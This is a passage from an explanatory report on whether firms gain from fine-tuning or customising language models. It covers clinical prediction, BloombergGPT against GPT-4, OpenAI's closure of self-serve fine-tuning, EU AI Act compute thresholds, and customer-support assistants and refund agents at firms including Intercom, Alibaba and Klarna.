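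The result for deaths fits NYU Langone's, where DeepSeek R1 also did well on that task. The readmission result is harder to reconcile, because it is far above the 71% that untuned models reached at best on the harder New York tasks, and also above Lang1's score of about 77%. Newer models may have overtaken Lang1, or Zhu's patients may have been easier to predict. Neither study tested GPT-5 and Lang1 on the same patients. Clinicians rated the leading model's explanations for its readmission predictions only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, so its high score may not reflect sound medical reasoning.

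Specialised models still did better than general ones when the input was a table of test results and codes instead of written notes. In predicting readmission from such tables, a specialised model scored 82.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.7%. But with very few training cases, general models could beat most of the specialised ones.

A hospital can also use both kinds together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a general model combine the findings of specialist models that read heart traces and ultrasound scans. The combination did better than either kind alone on three heart-care tasks. Specialised models can also need much less computing to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026) describes MedGemma, a medical model that any hospital can download, and reports that its smallest version needed 500 times less computing than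 the most computing-intensive model in the comparison.

### Confidentiality and local hosting

Hospitals may want a customised deployment even when a general model predicts just as well, because clinical notes identify patients. Using a supplier's cloud service means sending those notes to outside computers, possibly in another country. Wang, Wu and colleagues say Canadian privacy rules make this difficult. In August 2023, Alberta Health Services told staff not to put confidential information into unapproved AI programs such as ChatGPT.

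The simplest way to keep the notes inside the hospital is to run the model on the hospital's own computers, which makes the model's size important. At two bytes per weight, the 1-billion-weight Lang1 needs about 2 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary graphics card. DeepSeek R1 needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, slightly more than the combined memory of the eight-GPU servers on which NYU Langone fine-tuned its models. Jiang and colleagues add that a hospital with its own model can inspect and retrain it as its patients and paperwork change.

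But a hospital can host a model without training one. NYU Langone ran DeepSeek R1 and a Llama model with 70 billion weights on its own servers for the comparison, and Zhu and colleagues found that open models such as DeepSeek predicted about as well as the leading commercial ones. So although confidentiality is a strong reason to host a model locally, it is a much weaker reason to train one.

Contracts can make outside hosting acceptable too. Under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, a supplier that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the supplier may use and disclose the data, and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if feasible. A hospital can negotiate further terms, such as a ban on training with its data, a short retention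 period, or processing only in a named country. NYU Langone used a version of GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure service.

A contract cannot override a law against sending the data abroad or make leaked notes private again. Some hospitals remove names and other identifiers before sending notes out, but Jiang and colleagues warn that a language model may be able to identify the patient from what remains.

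## BloombergGPT and OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained its own language model more than two years before NYU Langone published Lang1. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model clearly beat several general models on financial tasks. By July 2023, however, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 scored higher on most of the public tasks where the two could be compared. In 2026 OpenAI began to close its own fine-tuning service, saying that newer models had made it less necessary. Other companies still sell fine-tuning, which can still be worthwhile for narrow, high-volume tasks or when a firm wants to keep its own copy of the weights.

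### Bloomberg's training run

Earlier specialised models in science and medicine had outperformed much larger general models, and Wu and colleagues concluded that general models could not replace specialised ones. But Bloomberg also had many tasks that needed general ability, so the team trained a model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, including websites, books, computer code and Wikipedia.

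Most of the financial text was public. About 298 billion tokens came from web pages Bloomberg selected for their financial content, and 14 billion came from company filings, nearly all of them in a public American database. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the whole collection. No rival could get NYU Langone's patient notes, but a company with a good collection of web pages could have gathered much of what Bloomberg used.

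BloombergGPT had 50.6 billion weights. Training took 512 GPUs about 53 days, or 650,000 GPU-hours, which *FinGPT* (2023) prices at $2.67 million. That figure excludes staff, data collection and any failed runs. Bloomberg had budgeted for 1.3 million GPU-hours and kept about 30% in reserve for failures and restarts. The team stopped training after 569 billion tokens because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text it had not seen.

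BloombergGPT's financial training text ended in July 2022. *FinGPT* points out that markets change quickly, so a model like this soon goes out of date, and retraining it is expensive.

### The lead over similar models

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models whose weights they could obtain: GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. On five public financial tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5%, while the others averaged 51.9% to 54.4%. BloombergGPT came first on four and a close second on the fifth.

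BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, which ask whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. A headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs sounds negative, but investors may welcome it. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6%, and none of the other models reached 21%. On social media posts, though, it scored only slightly higher than OPT, 72.4% to 71.4%.

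Some of the lead may have come from extra computing rather than financial text. Training GPT-NeoX took a third as much computing as training BloombergGPT, and training OPT took about 70% as much. BLOOM took more than twice as much, but only about a third of its training text was in English. The team chose which models to compare against partly because it could run them itself, and it did not run OpenAI's models on the financial tasks.

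### GPT-4 on the same tasks

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, made that comparison in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They tested OpenAI's models on eight sets of financial tasks using only prompts, some of which contained up to 20 worked examples. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and also included small models that they or other researchers had trained for each task.

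Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a contract contains 16 names, and a model marks 10 pieces of text as names, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is about 62%.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small specialised model |
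|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 79 | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named subject | 78.3 | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | 70.1 | 72.1 | – | 72.0 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 74.8 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 51.5 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two names are related | 29.5 | 46.9 | – | 56.3 |
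| Single questions about company reports | 63.9 | 78.0 | – | 68.9 |
| Linked questions about company reports | 59.9 | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

*Best result for each model, in per cent. The two question-answering rows show accuracy and the others show F1.*

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of their five shared tasks, and by 33 points on the linked questions. These required arithmetic on figures from company reports, so general reasoning probably mattered more than familiarity with financial language. On the single questions, GPT-4 matched the specialised model at 68.8%, and scored 78.0% when prompted to write out its reasoning. Financial experts score about 91%. ChatGPT made elementary mistakes, such as adding three amounts that total $2,672 million and getting $3,672 million.

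BloombergGPT still did better than GPT-4 at finding names, but a much simpler program beat both. The program used a conditional random field, a statistical method for labelling words that predates large language models. It scored 82.7% after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17.2% after training on general text.

Small specialised models also did better at sorting headlines and identifying relations. All three tasks depend on labelling conventions that a model can't deduce. Wu and colleagues give the example of a headline that begins "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter". Someone has to decide whether to label the news agency as a company in the story, and whether "Mr." is part of the name. Detailed written rules in the prompt might have narrowed the gap, especially with newer models that follow instructions better.

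The comparison was imperfect. Its headline test used six categories, while Bloomberg's used nine. The test questions were also public, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data. Li and colleagues also could not use Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT had its largest lead over the other models.

The financial text may still have been useful despite these results. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models did better because they were larger, and an equally large model trained on Bloomberg's archive might have done better still. But a company can only choose among the models available to it, and OpenAI could spread the cost of a large model over far more customers than Bloomberg could.

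### OpenAI's timetable

When OpenAI opened GPT‑4o to fine-tuning, it promised to invest further in customisation (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Less than two years later, it announced that it would close its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
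| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all fine-tuned copies |

A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. A customer who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use it. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family, had an earlier shutdown date of 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to arrange this with its sales team.

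*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formatting output correctly, and that prompting had become "cheaper and faster", so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. This fits the comparison by Li and colleagues, in which a better general model and a better prompt overtook specialised models on several tasks.

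Demand may have fallen for another reason, though. The newest models that OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists as available for fine-tuning date from April 2025. Customers had to choose between an older model they could train and a newer one they could not, and many would have picked the newer one even if training was still useful. Closing the service also saves OpenAI the expense of maintaining it. One customer made that point in the forum discussion *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* and complained that the closure removed much of the appeal of using OpenAI.

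OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026. Customers had used it to store test questions, run them against different models and grade the answers. OpenAI directs them to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Customers still need to test, so they have to move their evaluation sets and grading rules at about the same time as they replace their models.

### Replacing a fine-tuned model

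Suppose an insurer has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to sort incoming letters into 40 categories. The insurer cannot download the fine-tuned model, because OpenAI does not release the weights. Even with a copy, the insurer could not transfer the training to a newer model. In low-rank adaptation, for example, the added block BA corrects one block of weights, W. A new model has different weights, and perhaps blocks of a different size, so the old correction would not apply.

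The insurer can still reuse its training examples and evaluation set. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini, so the easiest first step is to give GPT-6 Luna a good prompt and test it on the evaluation set. If it sorts the letters well enough, the insurer does not need to train anything.

A small test may not settle the question. If a model gets a share p of n test letters right, the standard error of that share is

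√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the true accuracy usually lies within about two standard errors of the result. Suppose the old model sorts 92% of 500 letters correctly. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between about 89.6% and 94.4%. If the new model scores 90%, the insurer cannot tell which is better. With 2,000 letters, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 points either way. Staff could also concentrate on the letters where the two models disagree, since the others tell them nothing about which model is better.

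The average can hide an important change. The new model might be better at routine enquiries but worse at recognising complaints, which the insurer may have to answer by a legal deadline. It might also return a slightly different category name, which the insurer's other software would reject. The insurer needs to check each important category and test the whole process before it switches.

If the prompted model falls short, the insurer has to train a replacement with another supplier. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* advises setting up tests before any training and reserving some examples for them. It suggests starting with 50 carefully written examples, and rethinking the task or the prompt if they make no difference. The insurer already has its examples, but some may be out of date. If it has merged two departments since the last training, for instance, someone has to relabel the letters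 that used to go to either one.

Customers have to repeat this work whenever the supplier retires a model. OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six months' notice for its main models, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, acknowledged in 2025 that not every customer had "the bandwidth to retrain and evaluate" before an earlier deadline. It extended its support for fine-tuned models.

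Companies also risk paying to retrain a model that general models already outperform. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that the start-up Cosine had used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to solve 43.8% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues noted that leading models now solve more than 96%. A company that had kept retraining GPT-4o would probably have paid for a model that performed worse than these.

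### When fine-tuning can still pay

OpenAI's documentation still lists several advantages of fine-tuning. A company can train on more examples than would fit in a prompt, and it no longer has to send those examples with every request. It can also teach a small, fast model to do one task that would otherwise need a larger model.

One way to do this is distillation. The company first improves a prompt for a large model until the answers pass its tests. It then saves the good answers and uses them to train a small model. The small model may match the large one on that task while costing less and responding faster. Speed matters most for features such as Google's Smart Paste.

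Whether the saving justifies the upkeep depends mainly on volume. If training and retesting cost F, and the fine-tuned model saves s on each request, it pays for itself after

N = F / s

requests. Suppose each round of training and testing costs the insurer $10,000, mostly in staff time. Fine-tuning removes 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples from each prompt, at a price of $1 per million tokens, so it saves $0.002 per letter. The insurer would have to sort five million letters to recover its money. GPT-4.1 mini will have been available for about 21 months when it shuts down, so even a customer that fine-tuned it on the first day would need about 7,800 letters a day.

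Few insurers receive that many letters, but a social network handles far more posts. If the fine-tuned model is also more accurate, the reduction in errors can save much more than the shorter prompts do. But some suppliers charge less for instructions repeated across requests, which reduces the saving from shorter prompts.

The best evidence that specialised models are more accurate comes from tests in which they had learned something general models lacked, such as the labelling conventions in Li's study or the private code in Google's trial. But Li's comparison is now old, and general models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

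Sawers reports a similar view from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss says a few companies, such as Cursor, are training models more than ever, while most others have stopped and now work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize sells products for that work, as does Tessl, which published the article, so both companies benefit from this view.

### Companies that still sell training

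Some customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In February 2026, Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o for existing customers until at least the end of September, and promised to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions. Microsoft also promised to run fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training ends. In June 2026, it listed GPT-4.1's retirement date as 14 October 2026, which would keep fine-tuned copies running until October 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI.

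Microsoft also sells reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that the service was now generally available, but with restricted access. So OpenAI's email describes the end of a self-serve product, and some large customers can still train a newer OpenAI model through Microsoft.

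Customers could also still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in May 2026, through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, according to Sawers. Like OpenAI's customers, they can use their fine-tuned models only as long as the supplier keeps the base model running.

Amazon goes further with Nova Forge, a service for training its Nova models. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can start from an early checkpoint and mix in training data that Amazon has selected. Google used the same two remedies for catastrophic forgetting with Gemini. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* still described the service as available.

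Access costs $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, so the service suits companies with a lot of data and a task important enough to justify the price. Reddit, whose thousands of communities have different rules and kinds of humour, used it to train a model on its moderation records. It had previously relied on a collection of separate models. WorkOS, a software company, reports that the new model did better for Reddit than commercially available ones. This is weaker evidence than Google's randomised trial, because it comes from a promotional account of an early customer.

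Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. It opened to all customers in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Tinker uses low-rank adaptation to fine-tune open-weight models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Kimi K2, and charges per token. Customers can download the trained weights, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

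If the insurer had trained an open-weight model, it could decide when to replace the model instead of having a supplier retire it. It could keep running the same version for as long as it had suitable hardware, and could move it to another host if its supplier closed. The insurer would still have to maintain the software and fix security faults, and its model would fall further behind newer ones.

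Customers do not need a specialist company for this. Since late 2025, Microsoft has let them train several open-weight models, including Ministral 3B (a small model from the French company Mistral) and a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Microsoft charges half price for some of this training, which runs on spare computing capacity.

Further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests, so a company should repeat its safety tests as well as its accuracy tests.

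### European duties for firms that modify a model

In the European Union, a company that retrains a general-purpose model may take on legal duties as its provider. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 on when these duties apply to a company that modifies someone else's model.

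According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, it should use one-third of a fixed amount instead. The resulting threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with "systemic risk" (one-third of 10²⁵), a category that covers the most capable models, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models (one-third of 10²³).

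Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. By the 6 × N × D rule of thumb, one pass through BMW's ticket questions with the 70-billion-weight Llama takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 160,000 times less than the lower threshold. One pass through Tencent's code with a 7-billion-weight model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, roughly 2,000 times less than that threshold.

A trillion-token run like Google's on a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would take about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly six times the lower threshold but only about 6% of the higher one, so a company planning such a run would need to find out how much computing the original model took.

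A company that trains a model from scratch, as Bloomberg did, faces a different test. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10²³ operations to train. BloombergGPT took 2.36 × 10²³, so it would meet this criterion, although a model whose abilities are narrow enough can be an exception. The duties can still apply to a model kept in-house if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights.

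The Commission's FAQ still included the one-third test in April 2026. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data, not the whole original model.

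## A customer-support assistant built into one firm's workflow

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the first large studies of its subject, followed 5,172 customer-support staff at one firm. The firm introduced an assistant that used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on support conversations. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by 15% on average. This assistant could only suggest replies, but newer support systems can also take actions such as issuing refunds, so firms have to connect them to their records and make them follow spending limits and approval procedures.

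### Learning from the best staff

The firm is a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. Its support staff, most of whom work in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and staff spend most of that time finding out what is wrong.

An outside supplier fine-tuned GPT-3 on records of past chats, with labels for outcomes such as how long each chat took and whether it solved the problem. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers. A common way to do this is to multiply the loss on each example by a weight, w, so that training reduces

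w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

With made-up weights of 3 for a top performer's chat and 1 for an ordinary one, failing to imitate the top performer counts three times as much.

The best staff tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which stops them from solving the wrong problem. They also know when a customer needs reassurance. Much of this knowledge is sticky information in von Hippel's sense, because staff would struggle to write it down as rules. Training the assistant on their chats could transfer some of it without anyone having to write those rules.

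The assistant worked inside the chat software, where it suggested replies to staff and gave them links to the firm's internal technical documents. Customers did not see the suggestions, and staff could send, edit or ignore them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that staff followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats to learn from.

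### The staggered introduction

Staff had to take a three-hour online class before they could use the assistant. Only two people taught the class, and the firm had a limited budget, so members of the same team started at different times. On an average team, 5% of staff had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

This let the researchers use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among staff without the assistant from the change among staff who received it. Suppose staff who get the assistant go from 2.0 issues per hour to 2.5, while staff without it go from 1.8 to 2.0 over the same months. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues per hour.

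The study's actual estimate was also 0.30, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. This estimate allowed for lasting differences between individuals and for how long each had worked there. Without those adjustments, the gain appeared to be 24%, partly because the staff who got the assistant were already better than those who never did.

Managers decided who took the class and when, so the main comparison was not a randomised trial. The firm had randomly assigned about 50 staff in an earlier pilot, which gave similar results. But the researchers did not know who had been in the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with all the other staff.

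Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and staff handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

Weaker and newer staff gained the most. The fifth of staff who had performed worst before resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change in that rate and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. In a 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported slightly different gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices and less skilled staff.

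Staff seem to have improved partly by learning from the assistant. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, staff who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was mainly true of those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by about 14%. The saving was about 10% on the most common problems, such as password resets, which even novices know how to handle. On the rarest problems it was 11%, probably because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

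### No comparison with an off-the-shelf model

The study compared staff who had the customised assistant with staff who had no assistant. Neither group used unmodified GPT-3, or GPT-3 with a good prompt and the firm's manuals. The 15% therefore combines the effects of the model, the fine-tuning, the links to documents and the position of the suggestions in the chat window, and the study cannot show how much of it came from customising.

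After the firm introduced the assistant, the wording of weaker staff became more like that of stronger staff. This hints that the firm's own data mattered, since we would expect that change if the model was passing on the stronger staff's habits. But the assistant also made everyone's English more fluent, which a general model could do too. A current general model with retrieval might provide much of the benefit that needed fine-tuning in 2020.

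The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba later ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant, again with no off-the-shelf model for comparison. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 new support staff an assistant trained on service chats and order details from its shopping site, Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, the assistant suggested what each customer's problem was and what to offer them.

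Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Staff used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using them had roughly four times the effect of having access.

The weakest staff again gained the most. Among the top fifth of staff, however, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. Staff on Taobao handle several chats at once, and the top performers who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. A firm could avoid some of this decline by giving the assistant only to staff who benefit from it.

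Over the whole trial, the assistant made no measurable difference to how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba had not changed its rules on what staff could offer. The assistant could help staff explain a decision faster, but it did not give them authority to offer more refunds.

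### One refund, step by step

Fin, made by the company formerly called Intercom, is a well-documented example of a support agent that can pay refunds. Suppose the shop described earlier uses a similar agent, and a customer writes that a £120 toaster arrived broken.

The agent first checks the customer's identity. Fin's guide suggests asking for details such as an email address and the last four digits of a payment card, then comparing them with stored records. After a set number of failed attempts, the agent adds a security warning to the case and passes it to a person. Ordinary software should make the comparison, because a stranger might talk a language model into accepting a wrong answer.

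Next, the agent looks up the refund policy. A model can find and explain the relevant passage, but the guide recommends fixed code for rules such as a 30-day limit, so that the same dates always give the same result. The shop therefore has to state its policy more precisely than it would for a clerk, for example by specifying whether the 30 days start when the customer orders the toaster or when it arrives.

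The agent needs the order record to apply the rule. A connector to the shop's sales software looks up what the customer bought, when it arrived and what it cost. The refund amount should come from this record rather than the customer's message, which might contain a mistake or a lie.

The software then compares the £120 with the shop's £100 spending limit. A limit on each payment may not be enough, because someone with two £60 orders could get both refunds without approval. The shop might therefore also limit the total refunded to each customer.

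Because the toaster costs more than £100, the agent has to wait for a manager's decision. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* gives a similar example with a limit of 500. The agent tells the customer the request is under review, and sends a colleague the amount, the order number and the reason. The colleague can approve it, refuse it or take over the conversation. If nobody replies in time, the case goes to the support team.

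Intercom's *Procedures* documentation also describes a way to submit the colleague's answer through other software, so a shop could keep its existing approval system. The shop still has to set the limit sensibly, because a manager who receives 200 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

If the manager approves, the agent sends the refund through a connector to a payment service such as Stripe. The connection might fail after the service has paid but before the agent receives confirmation. If the agent then sent the refund again, the customer could get £240. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique reference, so that the payment service can recognise the second request as a repeat.

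The agent then notes the order number and the amount in the customer's record. The shop would also want to log who approved the refund and which version of the policy applied, in case the customer disputes the decision or an accountant asks about the payment.

Any of these steps can fail. The order system might be down, or the customer might insist that the record is wrong. The agent should then hand the case to a person with a note of what it has checked and done, so the customer does not have to start again. This matters most when it is unclear whether a payment went through.

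Small error rates add up over so many steps. If each of n steps goes right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole refund goes right with probability

pⁿ

If a refund takes eight steps and the assistant gets each one right 99% of the time, it would complete about 92% of refunds without an error, so about one in 13 would go wrong somewhere. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 99.2% without an error. Using fixed code for dates, limits and payments removes the model's errors from those steps, although the code can have faults of its own.

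Another approach is to give each model a smaller job. Anthropic describes a customer's agent, Rowan, that moves real money. A small model sorts incoming requests, and each goes to a sub-agent designed for one task. This shortens the instructions, which tends to make the results more reliable.

The product can include the pause for approval, the link to the payment service and the log as standard. The shop has to supply the figures of 30 days and £100, the name of a manager and a plan for requests that arrive at two in the morning.

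### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Each combination of AI product and business system used to need its own connector. A firm that wanted five AI products to reach all 20 of its systems could need 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With a common standard, each product and each system needs only one adapter, or 5 + 20 = 25 in all.

The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to Explore Agentic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), developers were downloading its two main software kits more than 97 million times a month by March 2026.

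The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) divides a connection into three parts. The host is the AI application, here the support agent. The client is the connector inside the host. The server is a program that gives access to another system, such as the shop's order database.

A server can offer data to read, ready-made prompts, and tools, which are functions the model can call. The shop's server might offer one tool that looks up an order by its number and another that refunds a given amount on an order. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the client sends the request in the protocol's standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result. If the shop replaces its AI supplier, the new product can use the same server as long as it supports the protocol.

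The Model Context Protocol is still changing. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, described the July 2026 revision as the biggest since the protocol's launch. Under the 2025 version, the client and server kept information about their connection between requests. In the newer version, each request contains everything the server needs. This should make large systems easier to run, but firms with older servers may have to update them.

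MCP standardises how an agent requests a refund, but it does not determine who should get one. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one request may involve a user, several servers, separate systems that grant permissions, and internal databases, sometimes across more than one organisation. Each firm has to decide which tools to offer and who may use them. Someone also has to explain what the firm's data mean, as OpenAI's staff did for the company's own tables.

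Permission to make payments is also harder to arrange than permission to read data. OpenAI's data agent could use the read permissions of the person asking the question. A support agent can likewise use a customer's permissions to look up that customer's orders, but customers cannot approve their own refunds. The firm has to give the agent some authority to issue them, and the limit on that authority has to hold even if a customer tricks the model into requesting more. It is therefore safest to enforce the limit in the server or the payment system, outside the model.

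### Results from Intercom and Klarna

Unlike the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Intercom's figures allow a comparison between a specialised model and current general ones. The company's agent originally used OpenAI's GPT models to write answers, and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) reported that the company had replaced Sonnet with Apex 1.0, a model it had trained on its own customer-service data.

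According to VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help in Intercom's tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed 69.6%. Intercom also said that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, and that Apex was faster and cheaper than the general models.

The company later trained a model for tasks with several steps, such as refunds. Fin reports that this model had 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations (false statements by the model) than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model the company tested for this work.

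These are all a supplier's own figures, and Intercom has a direct interest in the measure because it charges $0.99 for each resolution. A resolution rate also may not show whether the problem stayed solved. Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings but came back just as often.

Even taken at face value, the results are evidence for specialising a model in customer support, not in any one firm. Apex was trained on many companies' conversations, with identifying details removed, and Intercom uses it across its customers. It is therefore an off-the-shelf model for a particular kind of work, much like Cursor's coding model. Each customer customises the assistant through its procedures, connectors and limits.

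A customer testimonial on Intercom's website provides a little evidence of what that kind of customisation adds. Nuuly, a clothing-rental company, said its resolution rate rose by 10% after Fin began managing subscriptions, which amounted to about 20,000 conversations a month. This looks larger than Apex's two-point lead over the best general models in Intercom's tests, but Nuuly did not specify whether it meant 10% or 10 percentage points, and there was no control group.

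At Klarna, a Swedish payments company, a high rate of automation did not ensure good customer support. Its assistant, which uses OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million chats in its first month in early 2024, about two-thirds of the total. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had led to lower quality. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would invest more in human support but still considered itself "AI-first".

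Klarna only partly returned to human staff. It began a pilot with a new kind of support worker, while the assistant continued to handle two-thirds of enquiries, according to CX Dive. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues since the assistant's launch. ITPro noted that Siemiatkowski did not expect to rehire people in large numbers.

By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Like the earlier figures, this one comes from the company itself. The figures are consistent with a design in which AI answers the easy questions and people handle the rest, but they do not show whether a more capable model would have solved the quality problem.

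### Changing the process or fitting AI to it

In the refund example, the shop keeps its old process and adds an agent to it. Ethan Mollick, among others, argues that firms should change the process instead, because the old one reflects the limits of the people who carried it out. The shop may require a manager's approval above £100 only because new clerks could not see a customer's earlier refunds. An agent can check these in a second, so the shop might do better to approve most refunds automatically and have the manager examine unusual patterns once a week.

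Alibaba's trial gives this argument some support. The assistant sped up an existing process, but customers still came back with the same problems. Giving staff more authority or reducing damage to parcels might have helped more, although the trial did not test either.

Klarna's experience suggests the opposite. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* attributes the assistant's early success to improving existing processes, with clear instructions and good documentation, and advises against reinventing them completely. But Sequoia published this before Klarna acknowledged the problem with quality.

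Another reply is that many procedures reflect legal duties. A bank cannot drop identity checks because they slow its agent down, and a shop that skips them may reveal one customer's address to another. To prevent fraud, some rules also require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. If one agent does both, the firm loses that protection even though every step appears in the log.

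The law can also require a firm to change its process. The shop's policy excludes sale items, but British law generally gives customers 30 days to return faulty goods for a full refund, even if they bought them in a sale. An agent that followed the written policy would refuse some customers a refund they were entitled to. An experienced clerk might know to make an exception, so the shop has to find such exceptions before it turns the policy into code.

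However, the law rarely determines every step. It may require the shop to refund a broken toaster, but the shop decides whether a manager must approve refunds above £100. The shop could raise that limit gradually, using the log to check how often managers refused a refund that the agent would have paid.

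## AI suppliers that send engineers to their customers

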